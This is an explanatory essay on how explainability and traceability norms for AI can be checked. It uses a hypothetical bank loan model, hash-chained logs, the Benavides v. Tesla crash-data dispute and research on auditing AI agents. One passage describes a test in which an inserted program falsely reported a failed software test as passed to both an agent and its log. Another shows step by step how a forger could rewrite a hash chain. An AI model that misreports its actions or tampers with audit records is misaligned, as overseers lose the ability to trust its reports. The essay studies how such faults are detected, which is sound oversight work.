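# Verifying and enforcing explainability and traceability norms for AI systems

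## What explainability and traceability norms ask for

Explainability and traceability norms are rules and principles about what people can find out about the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An explainability norm requires that an output come with, or at least allow, reasons that a person can understand. A traceability norm requires that someone be able to trace an output back to the inputs, the data, the version of the system and the people behind it. Legislators, armed forces and standards bodies have all written such norms, including those in the European Union's AI Act and NATO's principles for military AI. The texts tend to give little detail about method. Explainability is one of the ideas underlying the AI Act, but the Act prescribes no technique for achieving it, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). A norm can therefore be in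 force before anyone has settled how to check whether a system meets it, or what to do about a maker whose system does not.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses a scoring model to decide on personal loans. An applicant scores below the pass mark, and the bank's software prints a refusal with three reasons: excessive obligations in relation to income, length of employment, and number of recent inquiries on the credit report. All three are on the checklist in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample refusal notices from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). US notices generally give up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, according to a rule notice in the Federal Register (2011).

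A model, in this setting, is a formula that turns the facts on an application into a score. A trained model is one whose numbers come from data: a program goes through the records of past borrowers and adjusts the numbers until the scores separate, as well as they can, the people who repaid from the people who did not. The adjustable numbers are the weights. In the simplest version of the bank's model there are only a few of them:

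score = 600 + 12 × (years in current job) − 4 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 15 × (recent credit inquiries)

The applicant, with one year in the job, debt payments at 50 percent of income and five inquiries, scores 337 points, below the pass mark of 400. A typical successful applicant, with six years in the job, debt payments at 30 percent and two inquiries, scores 522. Debts account for 80 points of the 185-point gap, employment for 60 and inquiries for 45, and the software prints the reasons in that order. Anyone can check the sum by hand. The CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring uses the same kind of comparison, listing the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls such models self-interpretable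 because the model is itself the explanation.

A neural network's decisions are harder to explain. The network may contain millions of weights, most of which multiply some intermediate quantity that matches nothing on the application form, so reading them would not help anybody. A bank that uses a network can instead get its three reasons from a separate program. The program makes slightly altered copies of the application, with a little less debt or one inquiry fewer, runs each copy through the network and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple formula, much like the one above, to those results, and the largest terms become the printed reasons. LIME, a widely used tool that Phillips and colleagues describe, works roughly like this. Such an explanation is called post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the output by studying the model from outside.

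The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the reasons come directly from the calculation that produced the refusal, as with the scorecard, or, as with the network, from an approximation of that calculation that may be good or bad.

### Traceable, explainable, transparent

People use the words "traceability", "explainability" and "transparency" loosely and often interchangeably. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), analysts at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, distinguish them in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, taking their definitions of traceability and explainability from Hunter Christie and colleagues. A system is traceable if one can follow particular outputs back to particular inputs. It is explainable if one can also say in words, not only in numbers, why it made a decision. Transparency is the extent to which the people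 concerned can get information about the system or its development. The paper treats traceability as necessary but not sufficient for explainability, and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for full transparency.

A decision can be traceable but unexplained, as the formula allows. Suppose the bank runs the neural network and logs the application as it arrived, the model version, the score, the time and the employee on duty. Two years later, the bank can rerun the application and get the same refusal with exactly the same score, but nobody there can say in words why the network scored it so low.

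The opposite case, the scorecard without its records, is harder. Any clerk can explain the scoring rule, but the bank adjusts the weights every quarter, overwrites the old ones and deletes each application once it has decided. When an applicant complains, the clerk can explain how the current scorecard would treat such a person but cannot show how the bank decided this application. Under the formula, an explainable system must be traceable. This one is traceable only in the sense that a person with an input can follow the steps to the output. Some guidelines use the word to mean documentation, which the bank has not kept. PANELFIT, a European guidelines project, summarises a requirement under which traceability consists of documenting the datasets, labelling, algorithms and decisions, so that people can later find out why a decision was wrong.

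The first half of the formula holds for computations but not for records. Meeting a norm that requires tracing an output to the model version and the people responsible takes records, which even a perfectly readable system may lack. A checker therefore has to test explainability and traceability separately, and a bank that wants to explain a particular refusal from last March needs both.

The second half of the formula depends on the word "full". If a bank published every weight of its network, it would provide a good deal of transparency as Sweijs and Romansky define it, in terms of access to information, but no explainability. It would fall short of full transparency only because readers could do so little with the weights. If the bank instead used a readable scorecard but kept it secret, the system would be explainable, but applicants would learn nothing from it.

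Verma and colleagues add a fourth term, auditability, which means that a system and the processes around it can be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The fully logged network could be highly auditable. A vendor's audit is therefore not enough to prove explainability, since an auditor can evaluate many things about a system without learning the reasons for any of its outputs.

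### Whether a norm can be checked and enforced

Sweijs and Romansky reviewed 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them military, and sorted their contents into seven areas, including explainability and traceability. They judged each area on three conditions that help a norm spread. Adoptability is the extent to which key actors are likely to agree to the norm, given their interests and values. Verifiability is whether one can establish that states comply, through formal means such as an inspection regime or informal ones such as monitoring by non-state groups. Enforceability is the extent to which someone can bring about compliance, usually together with verification. The definitions are about states, but they also apply fairly well to a regulator overseeing a bank.

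Sweijs and Romansky note that a norm can be unverifiable because it concerns something hard or impossible to observe, or because no institution has arranged for a checker to observe it. The loan case involves both problems. The reasons inside a neural network are hard to observe, while the bank's logs are easy to read for anyone with the authority to demand them. Enforcement can also come at different points, from controls on what goes into a system before anyone builds it to condemnation, legal responsibility and reparations after something has gone wrong.

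They rate explainability and traceability as medium for adoptability, feasible for verifiability and complicated for enforceability, which is fairly good in their scheme. By comparison, they rate accordance with international law as low for both verifiability and enforceability, and governability, the ability of people to step in and switch a system off, as low for enforceability. They think explainability and traceability have perhaps some of the most potential because auditors can examine models in many ways, such as reviewing the code and the training process, or fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or random inputs to see what breaks.

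These ratings are judgements based on a reading of the initiatives and the literature, without a scale or a trial inspection. The verdict on this pair of norms is one paragraph long and contains three claims, which deserve separate treatment because the evidence for them differs so much.

Sweijs and Romansky write that a system can be "checked and measured" for whether its makers built in a self-explaining mechanism, meaning a part or property designed to produce reasons for the system's own outputs. "Checked" seems fair, but the example doesn't support "measured", because a component is either present or absent.

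Explainability also remains difficult to measure because it is "context- and effect-based". Whether an explanation succeeds depends on who receives it, what they need it for, and what it does for them. The three printed reasons might satisfy a credit officer who wants to spot a data error but leave the applicant with no idea what to change.

The last claim, about enforcement, is the most tentative of the three. Sweijs and Romansky call enforcement complicated but think that progress "could be made" through standards and protocols in the production of systems. A production standard specifies in writing how makers must design, build, document and test a system, and a protocol is a fixed procedure that makers or an inspector follow step by step. This is plausible, since a regulator can reach a maker before sale more easily than it can police every refusal letter afterwards. But in assessing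 these two norms, Sweijs and Romansky name no existing standard that has brought about compliance with them.

### Three questions in place of one

Between the claim that a checker can find a mechanism and the claim that explainability is hard to measure there is a gap. A mechanism may be present, and its readers may be content, while the reasons it prints are false. "Is it explainable?" is too coarse a question to catch this. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and argument can bear. "This system is explainable" hardly qualifies as it stands. It does better as three questions:

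1. Is there a mechanism that produces reasons?
2. Are the reasons true of the system, in the sense that they correctly report what produced the output?
3. Does the person who receives the reasons understand them?

Whether a mechanism for giving explanations exists, whether people understand the explanations, and whether they are true are separate questions. If a bank programmed its printer to put the same three reasons on every refusal, it would have a mechanism and everyone would understand the letter, but the reasons would be false for many applicants. A printout of all the network's weights would be true, but nobody would understand it. An explanation that is true of the system is often called faithful, and faithfulness does not depend on whether the explanation persuades anyone.

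The US notice rules require a lender to give the true reasons for its decision, but not to explain them or say what would have changed the outcome. Under the CFPB appendix, a lender fails its duty if it ticks the nearest reason on the form when that was not the factor it actually used. It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the scorecard example, cutting debt payments from 50 to 34 percent of income would have raised the score to 401 and secured the loan, but nothing in the appendix obliges the bank to tell the applicant this.

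NIST's four principles, which Phillips and colleagues call explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits, require nearly the same things. The explanation principle requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Phillips and colleagues state that it sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with reasons that are wrong or unintelligible. This principle corresponds to the question about presence. Explanation accuracy requires the reasons to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. It differs from the accuracy of the decision, since the bank might be right that the applicant would default and still print the wrong reasons. The meaningful principle requires that the intended recipients understand the reasons.

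The knowledge limits principle has no counterpart among the three questions. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. If a bank trained its model on salaried workers and a fisherman with highly seasonal income applies, the system should pass the file to a person instead of producing a score with three reasons attached. The principle concerns when a system should give an answer more than how it should explain one, and Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate it.

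Accuracy and meaning also conflict, because a detailed account may be faithful but useless to most readers, while a brief, clear one leaves things out. When the draft of the principles came out, Jonathon Phillips said in a statement in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) that what satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with another background. The law firm Wiley, commenting on the draft in *Can AI Explain Itself?*, objected that how humans understand explanations "falls outside typical technical standard-setting". This objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce explainability through technical standards, because the applicant cares most about understanding the explanation. Wiley also complained that the draft seemed to demand reasons for every output, however trivial. The final version dropped the word "all" and acknowledged that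 some systems may need no explanations.

A human loan officer may not pass these tests. Phillips and colleagues applied the same four principles to humans and found that people do poorly, especially on accuracy. In experiments on choice blindness, participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. These findings don't excuse a bank whose software gives false reasons, but they suggest that a fluent, sincere-sounding reason is weak evidence of what produced a decision, whether a person or a machine gives it.

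### What the checker can see

How fully a checker can answer the three questions depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the checker can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the checker can also inspect the system's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) lists these as weights, activations (the intermediate quantities a network computes) and gradients (how the output responds to small changes). It classes documentation, code, data and the findings of internal tests separately as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, though typically not the training data. A statement that an auditor had "white-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what that access included.

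One paper calls black-box access insufficient and the other calls it the minimum that auditors should have. These positions are compatible, because a minimum need not be enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box test results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the system tested is the system in use. A bank's system can receive software updates after an inspection, as Sweijs and Romansky observe of military systems.

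For the loan, a black-box checker could submit a hundred invented applications that differ only in debt and see whether the score changes as the printed reason implies. A white-box checker could open the scorecard and calculate the score directly, but with the network, they would still have a lot to interpret even with full access to the weights. Neither kind of access shows whether people understand a reason such as "length of employment". To find that out, a checker has to show the letter to some applicants and ask them.

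## Traceability: records that can be checked

To find out what happened to a particular applicant on a particular day, a checker needs records made at the time and some reason to believe that nobody has altered them since. Test applications and the model's weights don't reveal what happened in a particular case.

### What a full trace contains

For the applicant who scored 337 against a pass mark of 400, a full trace would hold roughly the following.

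| Item | Entry for this refusal | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One year in the job, debts at 50 percent of income, five inquiries, and where each figure came from | Compare the figures with the applicant's payslips and credit report |
| Model and data version | That quarter's scorecard with its weights, and the past loans behind them | Repeat the sum with the right weights and look for faults in the training data |
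| Settings | The pass mark; for a neural network, also the software, hardware and any random seed | See whether the configuration caused the refusal |
| Output | 337, a refusal and three reasons | Compare the model's result with the letter |
| Time | When the application arrived, when the model scored it and when the letter went out | Put events in order and establish which version was in force |
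| Human action | Who opened the file, for how long, and what they did | Find out who was responsible and whether anyone really reviewed the case |

The bank has to store the input as it arrived, because the sources change. A checker who pulled the same credit report two years later would probably find a different number of inquiries, and each inquiry lowers the applicant's score by 15 points.

Even a complete trace doesn't guarantee that a rerun will match. A rerun of the scorecard will, but a rerun of a neural network may not. The network adds up very long series of numbers, the computer rounds as it goes, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests it is processing. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 if the machine adds from left to right, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the two fours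 first, the answer is 1010. Real computers keep many more digits, so for a credit score the difference would usually be tiny and matter only to an applicant right on the pass mark.

It can matter more for a language model, which produces text piece by piece and uses each piece as input for the next, so one different word early on may lead to a different paragraph. Many such models also pick words partly at random, by design. And if the bank rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn the version the bank used in March.

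A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that someone has falsified a log, and the bank should store the output itself instead of relying on regenerating it. A successful rerun shows that the logged model turns the logged input into the logged output, but not that the bank used that model at the time. To show this, the bank needs either a cryptographic proof that ties the output to the model or a log that it could not have rewritten without detection.

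### How a log can reveal tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a record. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single character changes the hash. In a hash-chained log, the program computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the records up to that point.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy rule behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. Starting from zero, the rule turns four records of the refused loan into these fingerprints.

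| Record | Event | Number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application arrives; debts as a percentage of income | 50 | 050 |
| 2 | Model returns a score | 337 | 687 |
| 3 | Loan officer reviews the file; time in seconds | 4 | 813 |
| 4 | Letter goes out; number of reasons | 3 | 694 |

Suppose the applicant complains, and someone at the bank changes the review time in record 3 from 4 seconds to 240.

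1. A checker recomputes the fingerprint of record 3. The sum 7 × 687 + 240 is 5049, which gives 049, but the log has 813. The check fails at record 3.
2. If the forger has also replaced 813 with 049, record 3 passes. Record 4 now works out at 7 × 49 + 3 = 346, but the log has 694, so the check fails there.
3. If the forger has replaced 694 with 346 as well, every record passes. Only someone who wrote down 694 beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

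The toy rule allows only a thousand fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another review time that gives 813 (1,004 seconds would do). SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2^256 possible values, which is meant to make such a search hopeless. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256 to chain its audit log. It also numbers the rows in order, so the checking program can tell a gap from an altered row. The operator can copy the latest hash to an outside store that does not allow overwriting. Without that copy, someone with full access could rewrite the entire table undetected.

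Deleting the end of the log is even easier than rewriting it. If the forger removes records 3 and 4, the two that remain pass every test. An outsider who holds the hash 694 would notice, but only because the bank had already lodged it. If a bank lodges its latest hash at midnight, a forger can revise any of that day's records until then.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

Other failures leave the chain intact. If the bank's software never records a refusal, no link will be broken. If the officer opens the file, goes to lunch and closes it an hour later, the log will show a review of 3,600 seconds, and the chain will preserve that misleading figure.

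A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed its entries, completeness if it contains every event it should, and truth if its entries describe what happened. If an outsider holds the latest hash in a log's hash chain, the chain is good evidence of integrity up to that point, but little evidence of completeness or truth. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of AI agents' records on a blockchain (a ledger of which many parties hold copies). It treats such a hash only as proof that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, and leaves questions of identity and authorisation to other controls. It also notes that people must still trust the operator if the operator alone runs the log.

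To test whether a log is complete and true, a checker needs a record that someone else keeps. In the loan case one probably exists already, because credit bureaus note each time a lender asks for someone's file. A checker could compare the bureau's list of the bank's requests for March with the applications in the bank's log. A request with no matching application would be a reason to ask questions, though the explanation might be innocent, such as an applicant who withdrew. Applications the bank turned away before asking the bureau would appear on neither list.

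### Recorders in robots and cars

The best-known model for such a record is the aircraft flight data recorder. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state. Investigators could use these records to work out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so who should answer for it. Despite its name, the device does not make moral judgements.

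Car regulators later adopted a narrower requirement, UN Regulation 157 (2020), for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's continuous attention until they issue a request to take over. The car must log events such as the system switching on or off, a request to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision. Each entry must include the date and time, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version in use. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and ensure it survives a serious crash.

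These entries do much to establish whether the person or the system was in control at a given moment. They don't include what the cameras picked up, so they would leave many questions unanswered for a regulator tracing the steps that led to an accident. Brundage and colleagues used that example in 2020 when they called for audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI. The regulation also excludes driver-assistance systems that require the driver's constant attention. The most instructive court case about a missing AI record concerns one of these systems, Tesla's Autopilot.

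### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while he looked for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

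Much of the dispute before trial was about one file. After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs data from its systems into what the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla's servers. Tesla can turn this into a video of what the car detected and what it was about to do. The Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui write in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the disputed snapshot immediately after the crash, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

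About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him some data and said it was corrupted. The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its indexes using the identifiers for the car's computer and for the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

The plaintiffs got the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. That October their experts, helped by a hacker known as greentheonly, found the snapshot in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. It was still marked for deletion, and the copy also contained the confirmation that Tesla had received it. In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote that Tesla had the data on its servers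 all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They asked the judge to enter judgment against the company or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused both, finding too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data wilfully. She called its failure to locate the file negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs, including fees for lawyers and experts. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, went further and accused Tesla of lying about the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server copy. Tesla's lawyer told them that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

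Awkwardly for traceability norms, the order implies that a company may be safer losing a record completely than losing one that the other side can recover. The most severe penalties require, among other things, that the missing evidence has harmed the other side's case. Bloom found no significant harm because the plaintiffs had recovered the file months before trial and still had time to prepare their case with it. Had they not recovered it, they would have had far more trouble proving that Tesla ever had it. If the car had also lodged a hash of the snapshot with an outside body when it uploaded the file, nobody could have concluded for years that no snapshot existed, although the hash alone would not have restored the contents.

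In the video the experts made from the snapshot, the system detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through the parked vehicle. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered 170 feet in just under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the system had failed to warn him. The record showed what the software had detected and planned, but not why it planned that path or who was to blame.

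In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to know how much the missing file contributed. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that the data dispute was irrelevant and had inflamed the jury, and it quoted a plaintiffs' expert who attributed the punitive damages to a cover-up. Two specialists in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed instead to weak driver monitoring, Tesla's marketing, and its failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, still listed the appeal as pending.

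The record reached the court five years late, and largely by luck, because the police had kept the computers and nothing had yet overwritten the deleted file. Mike Nelson, one of the two specialists, has had cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts were scattered across North America. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could no longer extract the data after a crash like this one.

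### Agents that call tools and other models

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine, an email program or another model. Its trace is longer than that of a single score, and errors can enter at every step. Suppose the bank's agent asks one model to read the applicant's bank statements, fetches a credit report and passes the figures to the scorecard. If the first model misreads debts of 30 percent of income as 50 percent, the scorecard returns 337 instead of 417, and the bank refuses a creditworthy applicant. The scorecard's own log would show no error. To find the mistake, a checker needs the version of each model, the exact request to each tool and its response, and an identifier that links the steps.

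Who writes the log also matters. Often it is the harness, the program that runs the model as an agent and passes its requests to tools. *Hearsay* (2026) compares the records of several harnesses with what passed between harness and model. Some discrepancies are only bookkeeping, but others would mislead a reader, as when a harness drops part of the model's output or records its own text, such as a timeout message, as the model's. In one experiment, an inserted program reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and to the log. A separate check, based on a record of programs' requests to the operating system, exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in the controls. This was a small test of one kind of false report, but it illustrates why a second record helps. The model had received the same false result as the log, so asking the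 model what had happened would not have revealed the error.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out what a checker needs before testing a statement such as "a person approves every external email". The statement must name a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. In the paper's invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The statement is rewritten to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission that named the recipient and the file and that a person had approved beforehand. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail keep separate records, and the results differ between emails.

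- For one, the agent's log names a permission, the server shows that a user approved it four seconds before delivery, and the gateway's hash of the attachment matches. It complied.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user clicked in the chat window, but the server, whose log is complete for the period, issued no permission. This single email refutes the claim about March.
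- For a third, the agent's log lacks the linking identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Nobody can say whether this email complied.

One violation disproves the claim, but to support it the firm must show that its records captured every such email and that each email complied. The firm can't show this with a log that only the agent writes, however well the log is signed and chained. Even complete records wouldn't establish what the user understood when approving.

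The method also applies to the bank. The claim "An officer reviews every refusal" is harder to check than it sounds because it doesn't define what counts as a review. If the bank's policy sets a minimum of two minutes, the four-second review in the log above refutes the claim. Without a minimum, the same entry arguably supports it.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The drafts they read from standards bodies do not specify this either. One draft, on how agents obtain permissions, gives a minimum list of log entries that includes the action but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent an email, without recording to whom.

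### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Storage costs little for decisions like the loan. At 10 kilobytes per trace, a million applications would fit into 10 gigabytes. Video and other sensor data take far more room. Labour probably costs more than storage, since someone has to define the entries, keep old model versions working and reconcile the log with outside records. Verma and colleagues write that in a fast-moving industry, developers working on several projects at once tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional. They also list poor logging among the obstacles to audits.

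Trade secrets make it harder to show records than to keep them. A bank can deposit a hash with an outsider without revealing anything useful about its model's weights, and produce the record only when a court or regulator demands it. But the record must be usable when it is produced. In the Insurance Journal piece, the engineer Philip Koopman describes a second store of data inside Teslas as complete but in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. A rule that required a log but not a documented format would leave outsiders dependent on the maker, or on people like greentheonly.

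Privacy is the more serious objection, because a full trace of a loan refusal includes the applicant's financial details, and a full trace of an agent's work may include private messages. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* would keep such material off the blockchain and publish only hashes. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of expired rows but keeps the rows. Its chain covers a hash of the contents instead of the contents, so the chain can still be verified afterwards, and the fact and outcome of each decision remain provable.

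This works well enough to prove that a refusal happened, but the checker can no longer rerun the application or see whether the debt figure was wrong. The remaining hash may also reveal the erased data. If it covers only a debt figure between 0 and 100 percent, anyone can hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matches, unless the bank mixed in a secret random value and destroyed that too. Keeping the contents longer gives the applicant less privacy but more time to challenge the decision. If the bank erases them before the deadline for complaints, the people most likely to ask about a refusal can no longer trace it.

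## Self-explaining mechanisms: checking that one was built in

Even a complete log does not give the reasons for a score, so an inspector has to find the part of the system that is supposed to produce them. Sweijs and Romansky think an inspector can do this, but the inspector and the maker first have to agree on what counts as a self-explaining mechanism.

### What counts as self-explaining

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives an exact definition. A system is self-explainable only if it is both the system that gives the explanation and the system that the explanation is about. In one of the paper's examples, a smart coffee machine fails to fill an order because it is still cleaning itself, and a smart home app later tells the customer why. The app explains the coffee machine's behavior, so the coffee machine does not count as self-explainable here.

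Whether a system explains itself depends on where one draws its boundary. If the bank buys its neural network from one vendor and a LIME-style explanation program from another, the network does not explain itself. If a single vendor sells both in one package, the package arguably does, although its explanations are no better. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argued that an AI system and its explanation tool should count as one unit, but warned that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, might treat them separately. A checker therefore needs to know whether the product includes an explanation mechanism and how closely that mechanism is tied to the decision.

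Leue and colleagues also want the definition to require correctness. In their final wording, an explanation is provably correct information that measurably helps someone in the target group to understand. This has the appeal of excluding a printer that puts the same three reasons on every refusal, but it would make presence much harder to check. Before saying that a mechanism exists, a checker would have to prove its output correct and test it on readers. The proof requires a correct model of the system from which to deduce the explanation. Engineers may have one for a coffee machine, but nobody has one for a trained network in terms that a loan officer could follow, which is why the bank wanted explanations. The simpler definition works better for a presence check, as long as nobody takes a pass as evidence that the reasons are true.

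Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, are stricter in a different way, requiring more than disclosure of how a system works. Ideally, the system detects when something relevant to the user has happened and generates an explanation for that user. On this view, the bank's scorecard, which anyone can check by hand, is not self-explaining until someone adds the software that prints the reasons. An unreadable network with that software might qualify. Their review of 105 studies found that most self-explaining approaches were still conceptual and that no standard existed for evaluating them.

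### From scorecards to bolt-on modules

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts networks with built-in reasons into five families by the form the reasons take: functions, concepts, prototypes, rules or attributions to inputs. For a checker, it is more useful to sort mechanisms by how closely the reasons are connected to the decision.

| Mechanism | Where the reasons come from | What happens if a checker removes it |
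|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or short rule list | The calculation itself | No decision is left |
| Self-explaining neural network | Concepts and relevances that the network multiplies and adds to get its output | The network has nothing to add up |
| Concept bottleneck model | Named concepts, which are the only input to the final stage | The final stage has nothing to work on |
| Prototype network | Similarity to typical cases, from which the network computes its output | The network has nothing to compare |
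| Run-time explanation component | A separate model of how the system behaves | The system carries on without explaining |
| Post hoc module | An approximation fitted around the finished output | The decision stays the same |

A rule list for the bank might read "refuse if debts exceed 45 percent of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than two years; otherwise accept". The rule determines the decision, so it is also the reason for it. A prototype network would refuse the applicant because the application is very close to that of a typical past borrower who defaulted. That reason is also part of the calculation, but it may not be clear to the applicant what "close" means.

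The best-known design for a run-time component is MAB-EX, short for monitor, analyse, build and explain. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for machines that combine software with physical parts. In the coffee machine, the component would monitor the machine's behaviour and work out that a failed order needs explaining. It would then look up the current state, "cleaning", and the events that led to it in a stored explanation model, and use them to build a message for the customer. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) points out that engineers can add such a layer to an existing system. This is convenient, but it means the layer can go out of date. If the manufacturer updates the cleaning routine but not the explanation model, customers will get explanations that no longer match what the machine does.

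### A network that adds up its own reasons

A self-explaining neural network is an attempt to keep the form of a scorecard without its rigidity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from this formula, where x is the input and i runs over a small number of concepts:

output = sum of relevance(i, x) × concept(i, x)

One part of the network works out how strongly each concept is present in the input. Another works out how much each concept should count for this particular input. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances. For the refused applicant, with a fixed starting value of 600 points, the list might look like this:

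| Concept | Value for this applicant | Relevance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt burden | 0.5 | −400 | −200 |
| Job stability | 0.1 | +120 | +12 |
| Recent credit-seeking | 0.5 | −150 | −75 |

The points sum to −263, so the score is 337, the same as on the scorecard. But unlike the scorecard's weights, the relevances can change from one applicant to another. An applicant with the same debts and inquiries but ten years in the job would have a job stability of 1.0. The network might have learned that debts matter less for such people and reduce the relevance of debt burden to −250. The score would then be 600 − 125 + 120 − 75 = 520. The scorecard would give 445, because it has to treat every percentage point of debt alike.

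Because of this freedom, the formula alone barely constrains the explanation. The network could also reach 337 with a relevance of −526 for debt burden and zero for the other two. Or it could use −2,630 for job stability and zero for the rest, which would attribute the whole refusal to the applicant's short time in the job. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

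The main constraint is that the relevances must vary slowly between similar inputs, so that around any one applicant the network behaves like a scorecard. If the relevance of debt burden is −400, reducing debt burden from 0.50 to 0.49 should raise the score by about 4 points. During training, a penalty pushes the relevances towards values that predict such changes correctly, and a setting determines how much the penalty counts relative to accurate predictions. If a maker sets it to zero, the network still has the right form and prints a list of reasons, but nothing ensures that the relevances show how the score would change. A checker should therefore ask for that setting as well as the network's architecture.

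The concepts must also be few and mean something to people. A bank could define its own. If designers have no list, the network can learn concepts from the data, but people then have to guess what each one represents by looking at typical examples. That would make it hard for a bank to explain a decision to an applicant. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

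### Forcing the decision through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models avoid the guessing because people choose and name the concepts before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two. The first part estimates each named concept from the raw input, and the second makes the prediction from those estimates alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match labels given by people. In one of their two tests, the network estimated ten clinical measures from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that estimate, and the model recalculates the grade.

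Suppose the bank wants a network to read a year of bank statements. With a bottleneck, the network has to condense thousands of transactions into debt burden, job stability and recent credit-seeking before it scores an applicant. If it has counted rent as loan repayments, an officer can correct the debt figure from 50 to 30 percent of income. If the final stage uses the scorecard's weights, the correction raises the score from 337 to 417 and the applicant gets the loan.

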